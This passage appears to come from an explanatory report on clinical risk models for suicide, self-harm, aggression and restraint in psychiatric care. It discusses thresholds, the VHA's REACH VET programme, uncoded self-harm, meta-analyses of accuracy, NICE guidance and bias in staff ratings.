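Even when a model's weights are easy to read, they show only that a predictor and an outcome tend to occur together. Barak-Corren and colleagues found that nicotine replacement therapy was a leading predictor of suicide attempts at the hospitals that treated adults, probably because people who smoke heavily have higher rates of mental illness and addiction. If so, withholding nicotine patches would not prevent suicide attempts. Weights can also change direction between hospitals. Levonorgestrel, a contraceptive, was associated with higher odds of an attempt at the children's hospital and, on average, lower odds at the others. This difference probably comes from who takes the drug and why.

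Some predictors make no clinical sense. In a model that identifies veterans who have self-harmed, a code for a tissue graft in the left armpit had a higher gain than borderline personality disorder. Gain is the average improvement across every point where the model used a predictor, so a rare code that helped once or twice can rank near the top.

This matters because ward staff look for things they can change to lower a patient's risk. If Maya's score is high partly because of a recent admission, discharging her sooner won't make her safer. A risk score can help staff decide whom to see first, but they need other evidence to choose a treatment.

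### Where to set the threshold

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what staff will do next. Let p be the probability of the event, B the benefit of acting on a true case, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting brings the benefit with probability p and the cost with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

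Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a conversation has a burden of 1, because it takes a nurse 20 minutes and may mildly annoy a patient who was fine. If talking to a patient who is about to self-harm has a benefit of 30, the threshold for a conversation is 1/(1 + 30), or 3.2%. Constant observation may prevent more harm, so suppose its benefit is 60. But it is far more intrusive and occupies a member of staff for the whole shift, so suppose its burden is 20. Its threshold is then 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. These values are invented, like the model, but they show why the two actions need different thresholds. A patient with both facts on record has a risk of 11.9%, which is high enough for a conversation but not for constant observation. A ward that put everyone above 3.2% under constant observation would be treating its patients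 badly even if every probability were correct.

The harm from constant observation also differs between patients. Someone who finds company at night reassuring is harmed less by it. If the harm for that patient is 5 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 7.7% and the same score would justify observation. No developer can build this difference into a fixed threshold, because finding it out depends on asking the patient. The benefit is also uncertain, because its estimate has to allow for the chance that the action fails, as constant observation did in Emily-May's case.

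The probability also needs to cover the same period as the action it informs. If the invented model's 11.9% risk over 30 days were spread evenly, the risk on any one day would be about 0.4%. The real risk is rarely so even, but clinicians can't tell from the score which days are the most dangerous.

The rule also assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are accurate and about 12 in every 100 patients with a score of 12% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* found that a model running live in a large health system gave inaccurate probabilities until the researchers recalibrated it.

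In practice, few developers choose a threshold by weighing benefits against harms. Barak-Corren and colleagues set theirs so that 90% of non-cases would fall below it, and the models then detected 38% of the patients who went on to attempt suicide. Perfalk and colleagues came closer to weighing the two by assessing their model's usefulness only at thresholds of up to 20%, because they thought clinicians were unlikely to tolerate a greater risk without acting. By the formula, a 20% threshold means that the benefit of helping a true case is four times the harm of intervening unnecessarily.

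The study of 73 teenagers shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. The researchers tried to detect suicide attempts in the past year, which the patients had reported in a confidential survey. The model marked individual notes as suggesting an attempt, and the researchers flagged a patient if the share of marked notes exceeded a threshold. They tested this on 15 patients, six of whom had made an attempt. A 20% threshold caught five of the six but wrongly flagged seven of the other nine. A 40% threshold caught only three and wrongly flagged one. Fifteen patients are far too few to estimate accuracy, but the trade-off is clear. The researchers preferred the lower threshold because they wanted to miss fewer patients, which is reasonable if a flag leads to a careful conversation about the past.

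### REACH VET

The best-known risk score in regular use belongs to the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Its programme, REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), is meant to find patients whose care should be reviewed, including some whom nobody has identified by asking about suicidal thoughts. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, an official who worked on the programme, reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had denied suicidal thoughts when asked a standard question.

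The VHA built its first version from records for 2009 to 2011. Researchers took every patient who had died by suicide and 1% of those who had survived each month, and fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables. Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School then helped cut these to 61 with a penalised regression. He explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that adding variables improves predictions up to a point and then makes them worse. The 61 included recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medicines, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder.

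REACH VET began nationally in 2017. The model runs once a month and flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, which came to about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator sees the list on a dashboard and contacts the right clinician, who reviews the patient's care and gets in touch with the patient. Because the threshold is a share of each facility's patients, a veteran could be flagged at one hospital but not at another with the same score. The number of flags also depends mainly on how many patients the VHA has, and would stay the same if everyone's risk doubled.

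Published accounts differ on the prediction window. The retraining study gives 30 days, while *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* gives 12 months. The difference may come from the original research, which used monthly data to build the model and then checked how well it predicted suicides over a year.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* cites early research in which the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VHA patients overall. Even so, suicide is rare enough that *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports a positive predictive value of 0.05%, or one death for every 2,000 flags. Under the threshold rule, acting on the average flag is worthwhile only if the benefit of reaching someone who would otherwise die is about 2,000 times the burden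 of contacting someone who wouldn't. Constant observation couldn't meet that condition, but a phone call and a review of care could well do so, especially as outreach may also help patients who are struggling but not about to die.

Kessler estimates that the flagged group accounts for only 2% to 3% of suicides among VHA patients. He argues that a model for recently hospitalised patients would find three times as many for the same money. It would also be more relevant to psychiatric wards because it could inform discharge planning. *Mortality risk and related adverse outcomes following discharge from inpatient psychiatric care* describes such a model, in which mental health problems contributed about half of the predictive performance, social circumstances a quarter and earlier suicidal behaviour only 15%.

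REACH VET 2.0 replaced the original model in June 2025. The original drew criticism in 2024 because it gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to any group of women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model built with ensemble methods from 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans. Critics could find the uneven weighting in the original because it had a short list of named variables with fixed weights, and a similar problem would be harder to spot in an ensemble with 650 predictors.

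### Aggression and restraint on the ward

Models for inpatients usually predict events over hours or days. Their inputs include static factors, such as age and past offences, and dynamic ones that can change during a stay, such as symptoms and whether the patient is taking medication. *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems* draws this distinction in its review of such tools. The models need dynamic factors because a score based only on static ones would not change with the patient's condition.

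*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* describes a model that predicts aggressive incidents from the structured records of 17,703 patients at a large psychiatric hospital. The data covered 42,719 days of observation, an average of fewer than three per patient, so the model deals mostly with short periods of care. A random forest performed best, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it produced false flags more often for some patient groups than others. A Dutch team led by Vincent Menger used clinical notes to predict inpatient violence. HealthExec's *Machine learning can flag violent patients before they strike* reports that accuracy fell from good to fair when the team applied a model trained on one patient population to another. Nurses in different hospitals write notes differently, so a hospital should test a text-based model on its own notes before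 relying on it.

The Danish restraint model is meant to warn staff early enough that they can offer more intensive treatment and avoid restraint. Danish wards strapped down 1,374 patients with belts in 2018, in 3,692 episodes, according to Aarhus University's *Big data can spot psychiatric inpatients*. *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes* linked the practice to blood clots, pneumonia and death within 30 days.

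Danielsen and colleagues used records of 8,869 admissions, in which staff restrained 100 patients during the window. At a specificity of 94%, the random forest flagged 56% of those patients. Across all the admissions, that would mean 56 correct flags and about 530 false ones, so roughly one flagged patient in ten would go on to be restrained. That probability is high enough to justify extra time with a nurse but far too low to justify restraining anyone early.

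Restraint is an awkward outcome to predict because staff decide when to use it. The model learns from past decisions to restrain patients, which depended on staffing, training and prejudice as well as on the patients' behaviour. If nurses respond to a warning by calming the patient and so avoid restraint, the record will contain no restraint, and a model retrained on it could give similar patients low risk scores.

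In 2024 Perfalk and colleagues, who work with some of the same researchers, wrote that they were putting a tool based on the restraint model into clinical practice. *Coercion and Restraint in EHRs using Machine Learning*, a software package from a student thesis, also builds on the 2019 study. Researchers can use it to train and test newer versions of the model on records from the same region.

### When the record leaves out the self-harm

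Patient records are often inaccurate about self-harm, but all these models treat them as correct. Many developers identify cases by diagnosis codes, the standard labels that staff enter for billing and statistics, and count everyone without a code as a non-case. But *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) points out that a missing code doesn't show that a patient never had the condition, because staff don't routinely record that a condition is absent.

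In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) applied the PULSNAR method to 1,329,120 veterans, a random quarter of those with at least two years in the VHA's records. Of these, 24,625 (1.85%) had a code for self-harm at any time. The researchers trained an XGBoost model to distinguish these veterans from the rest, then estimated how many of the rest resembled them closely enough to be uncoded cases.

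The estimate depends heavily on which cases go uncoded. If the coded patients were a random sample of everyone who had self-harmed, 1.65% of the uncoded veterans would also be cases. But staff are probably more likely to code severe or obvious incidents. PULSNAR allows for this by dividing the coded patients into groups (14 in this study) and estimating the uncoded cases for each group separately, which raised the estimate to 8.77%.

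To check the model's estimate, four reviewers searched the full charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one at each percentage point of estimated probability from 1% to 97%, and discussed every case with a psychiatrist. They found documented self-harm in 39, whereas the model's probabilities implied about 48. The researchers therefore subtracted 0.54 from every uncoded veteran's log-odds, which lowered the estimate to 6.18%, or about 80,600 people. By this adjusted estimate, codes had captured 23.4% of the veterans with documented self-harm (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

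The claim about 1.3 million people depends on a correction based on only 97 charts, and the reviewers disagreed about whether to count some acts, such as hitting a wall in anger. But even at the top of the confidence interval, more than two-thirds of these veterans have no code, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that codes miss most of them. The model is much less reliable about individuals. Its AUROC against the chart review was only 0.68, and half of the veterans it classified as cases had no self-harm in their notes. It is useful for estimating how many cases are missing and for deciding which charts to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify adding self-harm to someone's history.

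Kumar and colleagues suggest several reasons for the missing codes. An injury code has to state whether the injury was deliberate, and staff often choose "accidental" when the notes are unclear. VHA facilities receive money for each enrolled patient rather than each service, so they have less incentive to code everything. Some veterans had attempted suicide before they enrolled, and only the notes recorded those attempts. The VHA also has separate forms for reporting suicidal behaviour, so its staff may know about incidents that have no code. Finding the missing cases in the notes is difficult, since a chart could exceed 500,000 lines and took between 25 minutes and two hours to review. In 11 of the 39 positive charts, at least one reviewer missed the evidence despite having search tools.

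The notes are incomplete as well. Carson and colleagues cite a British survey in which 20% of adolescent patients reported self-harm that was missing from their clinical record. Codes can also record suicide attempts that did not happen. Barak-Corren and colleagues accepted codes for suicide attempts if clinicians who reviewed the notes confirmed more than 70% of cases, so up to three in ten of their cases may not have been attempts.

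How missing cases distort a model depends on which cases are missing. If codes captured a random 23.4% of cases, the model could still rank patients correctly, but its probabilities would be about four times too low. A score of 3% would mean a real risk of about 13%, enough to change what staff should do under the threshold rule. If codes mostly capture severe incidents that needed medical treatment, the ranking also becomes less accurate, because the model learns to find patients whose self-harm gets coded and gives low scores to those who hide it. Testing the model on the same codes won't reveal the problem, because a patient whom the model correctly flags counts as a false positive if nobody coded their self-harm.

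REACH VET avoids part of this difficulty because its outcome is death by suicide, which the VHA takes from death certificates. McCarthy notes that reports from VHA sites identify only about one in three suicides among VHA patients. But the model's predictors include past suicide attempts, and those still depend on what staff recorded. If Maya's earlier self-harm appears in an old note and nobody gave it a code, the invented model would leave out the 1.2 and put her risk at 3.9% instead of 11.9%.

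## How accurate are the flags?

Models that predict suicide and self-harm rank patients better than chance, but most of the patients they flag do not harm themselves in the period the score covers. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about whether it makes the scores useless. How useful the scores are depends on how common the event is, how often the software makes a prediction and what staff do when it flags someone.

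### How a decent model produces mostly false flags

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom will harm themselves in the next month. The model flags 30 of the 50 who will and 95 of the 950 who won't, so 24% of its flags are correct. At a hospital where only 0.5% of 1,000 patients will harm themselves, the same model flags three of the five who will and about 100 of the 995 who won't, so about 3% of its flags are correct.

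The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of the event:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

odds after a flag = odds before × 6

At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95. A flag raises them to 30 to 95, a probability of 24%. The table also includes the 43% rate mentioned earlier for units that treat patients involved with the justice system.

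| Base rate | True flags per 1,000 patients | False flags | Flags that are correct | Risk for a patient without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 258 | 57 | 82% | 25% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 100 | 3% | 0.2% |

At the American rate of 3.2 suicides per 100,000 admissions, a patient flagged for suicide risk on an ordinary ward would have six times the average risk, but about one flag in 5,200 would be correct.

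People misread these figures in ways that both overstate and understate how accurate the tools are. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails*, a plan for a pilot study, cites accuracy estimates around 0.9 and takes them to mean that predictions are right nearly 90% of the time. Even if they are, most of the flags can still be wrong. At a base rate of 5%, the invented model classifies 885 of the 1,000 patients correctly, yet three-quarters of its flags are false. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) makes the opposite mistake. It says that risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore wrong more than 95% of the time, but that error rate applies only to their flags. Most patients get no flag, and for nearly all of them that is correct.

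### What 53 studies found

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for studies that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They found 53 with enough data to analyse, covering 35 million records and 249,000 events. Thirty of the studies were American. Thirty-six were cohort studies, in which researchers took a group of patients and recorded who later had the event. The other 17 were case-control studies, in which researchers started with people who had already had the event and chose others for comparison.

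The reviewers pooled the results wherever at least five studies had the same design and outcome.

| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
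| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The predictive values apply at the base rates in the cohort studies, which were 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for the combined outcome. In those studies, the models missed more than half of the patients who harmed themselves or died by suicide, and about five in six flags for self-harm were false.

The specificity of 95% partly reflects how the reviewers chose thresholds. When a study reported several, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores. If an event is rare, flagging 5% of patients gives a specificity of about 95% regardless of how good the model is. The sensitivity of 45% also reflects this strict threshold. A lower one would have caught more cases but raised more false flags.

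The review's figures for unflagged patients look wrong. It reports that 96% of them in the cohort studies, and 90% in the case-control studies, did not harm themselves. But at a base rate of 2.1%, 97.9% of all patients do not harm themselves, and the share should be higher among unflagged patients. The review's likelihood ratios give a figure of about 99%. The predictive values for flagged patients are consistent with the review's other numbers.

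The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, meaning that the design was unlikely to have distorted the results. They rated 26 as high risk and 24 as unclear. Only 11 studies explained how they chose their sample size, and 19 described how they handled missing data.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening patients or choosing who gets treatment, and that they do no better than older risk scales, the questionnaires and checklists that staff score by hand. The second conclusion is less certain because it relies on earlier reviews of the scales, not a test of both methods on the same patients. Doing no better than the scales would be a poor result. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises research in which most scales predicted repeat self-harm no better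 than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

### Why case-control studies flatter a model

Researchers who run a case-control study choose how many cases to include, which sets the base rate. In a 2019 British study by Bittar and colleagues, one of the 53, software that reads clinical notes had almost the same accuracy as the invented model, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 90%. Cases made up a fifth of the sample, and 61% of the flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 86% of flags would be correct if half the sample were cases, about 25% at a base rate of 5%, and 3% at a base rate of 0.5%.

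Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying the cohort base rates to both kinds of study, which is why the predictive values for self-harm in the table are so close.

The choice of comparison group is harder to correct for. One Turkish study compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy volunteers. Telling those groups apart is much easier than working out which of 20 people is in danger on a psychiatric ward, where everyone is ill and many have harmed themselves before. Differences in comparison groups probably explain much of the gap in AUROC between the case-control studies (0.93) and the cohort studies (0.80).

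A model can also look impressive because it was tested on past events. *Integrating thyroid function and psychometric profiles for lifetime suicide-attempt risk stratification* reports an AUROC of 0.962 for identifying which people with bipolar disorder had ever attempted suicide. The researchers caution that this result reflects associations at one point in time, not an ability to predict.

### A second review with a kinder verdict

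Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review led from the University of Oxford. It covered 167 models, including ordinary regressions as well as machine learning. The review focused mainly on external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a different place or period. Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the models, in 29 tests.

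The reviewers found that five models performed well, meaning that they ranked new patients well and gave probabilities that roughly matched what happened. One, OxMIS, estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues in the United States, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or death within 90 days of an outpatient visit.

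Across the field as a whole, the Oxford team rated all 167 development studies and all but two of the validations at high risk of bias. Only 9% of the development studies checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. For a quarter of the models, developers had artificially evened out the numbers of cases and non-cases in the training data, which makes predicted risks far too high. They corrected the probabilities afterwards for only one of these models. Some models could never work in a clinic because they relied on information gathered right up to the event, and nobody knows in advance when it will happen.

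Both reviews include a 2018 study by Simon and colleagues. The Oxford reviewers count its models among the five successes. Spittal and colleagues' table lists its results for suicide after a mental health visit as 48% sensitivity, 96% specificity and a positive predictive value of 0.3%. Both assessments are fair, because a model can correctly estimate that a patient has a 0.3% chance of dying by suicide in the next 90 days, which is many times the average, and a flag based on that estimate will still be false more than 99% of the time.

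The reviews mostly answer different questions. The Oxford team asked whether any models give trustworthy probabilities for new patients, and Spittal's team asked whether flags predict self-harm accurately enough to be used to decide who gets care. None of the 53 studies in Spittal's review covers OxMIS, the best-tested of the five models. The reviews do disagree about clinical guidelines. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call pessimism about suicide prediction unfounded and want guideline writers to consider these models, whereas Spittal's team see no reason to change the guidelines.

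Even the best models are least accurate at the highest scores, which are the ones that trigger flags. For patients in the top 0.5% of predicted risk, the Simon models overestimated suicide risk by a factor of two to four. OxMIS also overestimated risk among its highest-scoring patients, although only 1.3% of people in one validation scored that high. A hospital that flags only the top scores should therefore check those predicted risks against outcomes in its own patients.

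In *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, Liu, Li and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found a sensitivity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.84 for suicide attempts. But only five of the studies used external validation, and nine were surveys at a single point in time, so both figures are likely to be lower in a new hospital.

### Alerts that repeat all day

A monitoring system checks every room repeatedly, while a risk score may run only once a day or once a month. Even a very small error rate in a monitoring system can therefore produce many false alerts.

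On a 20-bed ward, software that checks each bed every 15 minutes makes 1,920 checks a day, nearly all of them when nobody is in danger. With a specificity of 99%, it will raise about 19 false alerts a day, or one every 75 minutes.

Suppose the ward has one incident of self-harm a week and the software detects it every time. Staff would receive about 134 false alerts for each true one. Sensitivity is already perfect, so cutting false alerts to one a day would require raising specificity to 99.95%. If the software checked every 15 seconds with the original specificity, it would raise more than 1,100 false alerts a day.

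As with the wristband, some false alerts would merge into longer ones. Developers can also make the software wait for two or three positive checks in a row before sounding an alert. This reduces false alerts but delays true ones, which matters a great deal if a patient has collapsed.

The 99% is an assumption. A ward could measure its own figure by logging every alert for a few weeks and recording what staff found. Staff would need to agree beforehand whether a bathroom alert for a long shower counts as correct.

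### Models, clinicians and patients' own answers

Ward staff make predictions with or without software, so a fair test compares the model with what they would otherwise rely on. The best-known comparison, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022), studied 1,818 adults who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems between 2015 and 2017. The treating clinicians rated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within the next month and the next six months. A model calculated a score from the patient's health record, and the patient spent about 25 minutes answering questions on a tablet. The researchers then built predictions from each source alone and from combinations of them.

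| Source of the prediction | AUROC at one month | AUROC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health record | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and health record | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the record's small advantage over the clinicians could be due to chance. The patients' own answers were clearly more accurate than the clinicians at six months. Twenty of the questions, combined with the record, worked about as well as the full questionnaire.

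The study may have underestimated the clinicians' accuracy. They estimated how likely an attempt would be if the patient went untreated, but the patients then received care, so a doctor who recognised the danger and acted on it could end up with a wrong prediction. Predictions based on patients' answers may also have had an advantage, because the researchers learned of many later attempts from follow-up surveys, and someone who is open on one questionnaire is likely to be open on the next. About 40% of patients did not complete the one-month survey. The study also excluded people who were acutely psychotic or intoxicated, and many patients on a psychiatric ward are too unwell to complete a 25-minute questionnaire.

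The combined model placed about a quarter of patients in its high-risk group. In the first month, 31% of that group attempted suicide, and the group accounted for 65% of all attempts. A predictive value of 31% is far higher than most in this field, but mainly because 12.9% of the whole sample attempted suicide within a month. Being in the high-risk group multiplied a patient's odds of an attempt by only about three.

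Newer research has used clinicians' judgements as inputs to models instead of comparing the two. A 2025 study by Bentley and colleagues, which Spittal and colleagues include, used clinicians' risk assessments to predict suicide attempts in a large American health system. Its model identified 70% of cases over 180 days, with a specificity of 87%. The base rate was 0.4%, so only 2.2% of the flags were correct.

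Language models that read clinical notes have produced some of the most striking results. In a 2025 Spanish study by Martinez-Romo and colleagues, a model called Guardian-BERT detected 91% of cases with a specificity of 97%, and 87% of its flags were correct. But this was a case-control study of 778 people, 18% of whom were cases. At the 2.1% base rate of the cohort studies, about 40% of the flags would be correct, which would still be excellent if it held up. The cases were patients already treated for self-harm, so the model may partly have been detecting a known history in the notes.

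A 2024 study by Carson's team is closer to what a ward would experience. It used notes and structured data to predict self-harm among teenagers in the 90 days after they left a psychiatric unit. About ten of the 558 patients in the test group harmed themselves. The model flagged eight of them and around 130 patients who did not, so 5.8% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). With so few cases, catching one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

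Hospitals can also combine a model with screening questions. Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) studied this for American Indian patients in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, comparing running the two tests side by side with running one after the other. If the model and the questions each had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors were unrelated, flagging only patients who are positive on both would give 18 true and about 10 false flags per 1,000 patients at a base rate of 5%. That makes 65% of the flags correct, but it misses 32 of the 50 cases. Flagging anyone who is positive on either would catch 42 cases but raise about 180 false flags. The actual gain from combining them would be smaller because real errors are related, since a patient who hides self-harm from the nurse has probably kept it out of the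 record too.

### Very little of this evidence comes from during an admission

The team deciding on Maya's leave need to know her risk this afternoon, but none of the 53 studies reports a prediction window shorter than 30 days, although nine don't report a window at all. About six of the studies looked at psychiatric inpatients, and at least three of those examined outcomes after discharge. In the Oxford review, only 10% of the models and validations came from inpatient mental health care, and for 41% the reviewers could not tell when a clinician was supposed to use the model.

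Accuracy figures for long prediction windows don't apply to short ones, because fewer patients have the outcome in a shorter window. Spittal and colleagues put the risk of self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital at 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks. For a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10, this difference lowers the share of correct flags from 41% to about 18%. Over a single day, the share would be far lower. In a Danish study of discharged patients, 0.3% of flags for suicide within 30 days were correct. In a 2025 study of veterans treated as psychiatric inpatients, the figure was 1.6% over 180 days.

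Short-term models also have very few events to learn from. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* followed 602 depressed patients aged 15 to 24 in China for 30 days after treatment. Thirty attempted suicide, only nine of them in the test group. A fifth of the patients in the top tenth of scores attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest, but with so few events the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

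The models described earlier that do cover the first hours and days of an admission predict aggression or restraint, not self-harm.

### Should a score decide who gets care?

Official guidance in England tells staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk. This advice appears in *Self-harm* (NG225), a clinical guideline for the health service published in 2022 by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Professionals must take the guideline into account, but following it is not mandatory. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) repeats its main prohibitions. NG225 covers people who have self-harmed, while NHS England applies the advice to all mental health practitioners, including those on wards. Both documents advise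 staff to ask what the patient needs and work out with them how to stay safe.

Staff had rated 80% of the mental health patients who die by suicide as at low or no risk when they last saw them. NHS England calls this the low-risk paradox and bases its case on it. The figure is good evidence that a low rating shouldn't reassure anyone. It is weaker evidence that the ratings contain no information, because that depends on how many patients get each rating. If staff rated 95% of all patients as at low or no risk, the other 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, four times their share of patients. The figure also describes ratings by staff, which may be more or less accurate than a model's.

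There is little research behind NG225. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies that compared outcomes with and without risk assessment, including assessment by machine learning, and found none. It included two British studies that compared different kinds of staff, though it acknowledged that neither met its criteria. The committee relied mostly on its own experience, and it decided against recommending research on machine learning because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

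Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticize this reasoning. They point out that trials of a prediction tool's effect on patients are rare throughout medicine, and that NICE disregarded a large body of research on how well the tools predict. NICE's committee worried that hospitals would use low scores to deny care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept the concern but note that clinicians can also deny care without a tool, and nobody has shown which happens more often. They prefer the 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which treats the effect of prediction models on suicide rates as unknown and makes it a research priority. They do not want hospitals to adopt models before testing them properly.

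Researchers on both sides have a stake in the answer. Fazel helped develop OxMIS and was the senior researcher on the Oxford review. Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, whose work underlies the NHS England guidance, co-wrote Spittal's review, and Kapur led one of the two studies that NICE included.

The defenders' best practical argument is that a flag that is probably false can still justify a cheap, harmless action, which follows from the threshold rule in the previous section. Spittal and colleagues consider only those combinations of accuracy and base rate clinically useful in which nearly 80% of flags would be correct. That standard is far too strict for a conversation with a patient, though it might be sensible for constant observation. The defenders also cite a simulation in which, at a specificity of 95%, a sensitivity of 17% was enough to make follow-up calls or messages to flagged patients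 worth the money, and 36% was enough for cognitive behavioural therapy. The pooled models meet both conditions.

They reply that more than half of the people who need help would be unflagged and would miss out. They would rather offer every patient who self-harms an assessment and effective aftercare, such as a safety plan, without using a score. Nock and colleagues, who are much keener on prediction, agree about the cheapest measures. Even the lowest-risk patients in their emergency department were at enough risk to make safety planning worthwhile, so a model would add nothing to that decision.

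A score is therefore useful only for actions that a ward can't offer everyone but that are less intrusive than constant observation, such as an extra hour with a psychologist. Staff don't need a flag for something they can offer every patient, and a flag that is usually false can't justify something as intrusive as constant observation. Trials are needed to test whether a score helps even in the cases that remain. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe one under way in three American health systems, which is comparing suicide attempts with and without a model in use.

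For now, the evidence most strongly supports NG225's advice against using scores to withhold care. In the first example above, 20 of the 50 patients who would harm themselves had no flag, and discharging them for that reason would be dangerous. The evidence against using a high score to prompt extra care is weaker. If Maya's high score is a false flag, the psychiatrist might lose ten minutes reading her old notes before deciding about leave, but Maya would lose the afternoon with her sister if the team kept her in because of the score.

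## Which patients are wrongly flagged more often?

All the accuracy figures so far are averages across patients, and a model with a good average can still make most of its mistakes on certain groups. The usual check is to compare each group's false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. If the rate is 10% for one group and 20% for another, and staff respond to every flag the same way, a patient in the second group who would not have hurt anyone is twice as likely to lose an afternoon's leave.

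Researchers at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto ran this check on the aggression model described earlier. Their 2026 paper, *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care*, compares the model's false positive rates by race, gender, housing and police involvement at admission. They found differences that the model's respectable overall AUROC had not shown. Not every developer makes this comparison. In *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues (2026) present an early-warning system for psychiatric inpatients that outperformed existing clinical tools, but they leave its effect on equity to future work.

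False flags for aggression are especially worrying because staff may respond by restricting the patient instead of providing extra care. A frightened patient may then fight the restriction, and the flag will appear correct in the record.

### Staff judgements become data

A model learns from what staff wrote about patients, so it also learns their prejudices. The Danish models included staff opinions among their inputs, and the outcome they predicted could itself be a staff decision. Even an "aggressive incident" is recorded only if a nurse decides, for example, that a patient who shouted was being aggressive and not just upset.

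Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) looked for bias in staff ratings of violence risk at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital, using records of 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients. Patients whom staff rated as high risk but who did not become violent were more likely to be male than female, and more likely to be Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern than White. When the researchers adjusted for all the factors together, the differences by gender and race shrank or were no longer statistically significant. Patients who had arrived with the police were still about twice as likely as those who came by themselves to get a high rating that proved wrong (risk ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). Supportive or unstable housing and most diagnoses other than depression and anxiety also remained linked to wrong high ratings.

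Race can still matter despite the adjusted result. If the police bring in Black patients more often, Black patients will get more mistaken ratings even from a nurse who considers only how patients arrived. A model trained on these ratings could learn the same pattern from police admission and housing, even without data on race.

### Closer watching produces more incidents

Bias can also come from how closely staff watch each patient. Suppose 200 patients each threaten someone three times a month. Staff notice all three threats from a patient under closer observation, but only one from a patient on general checks. Half the patients came in with the police, and staff are warier of them from the start.

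| | Brought in by police | Came by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Actual incidents in a month | 300 | 300 |
| Patients under closer observation | 60 | 20 |
| Recorded incidents | 220 | 140 |

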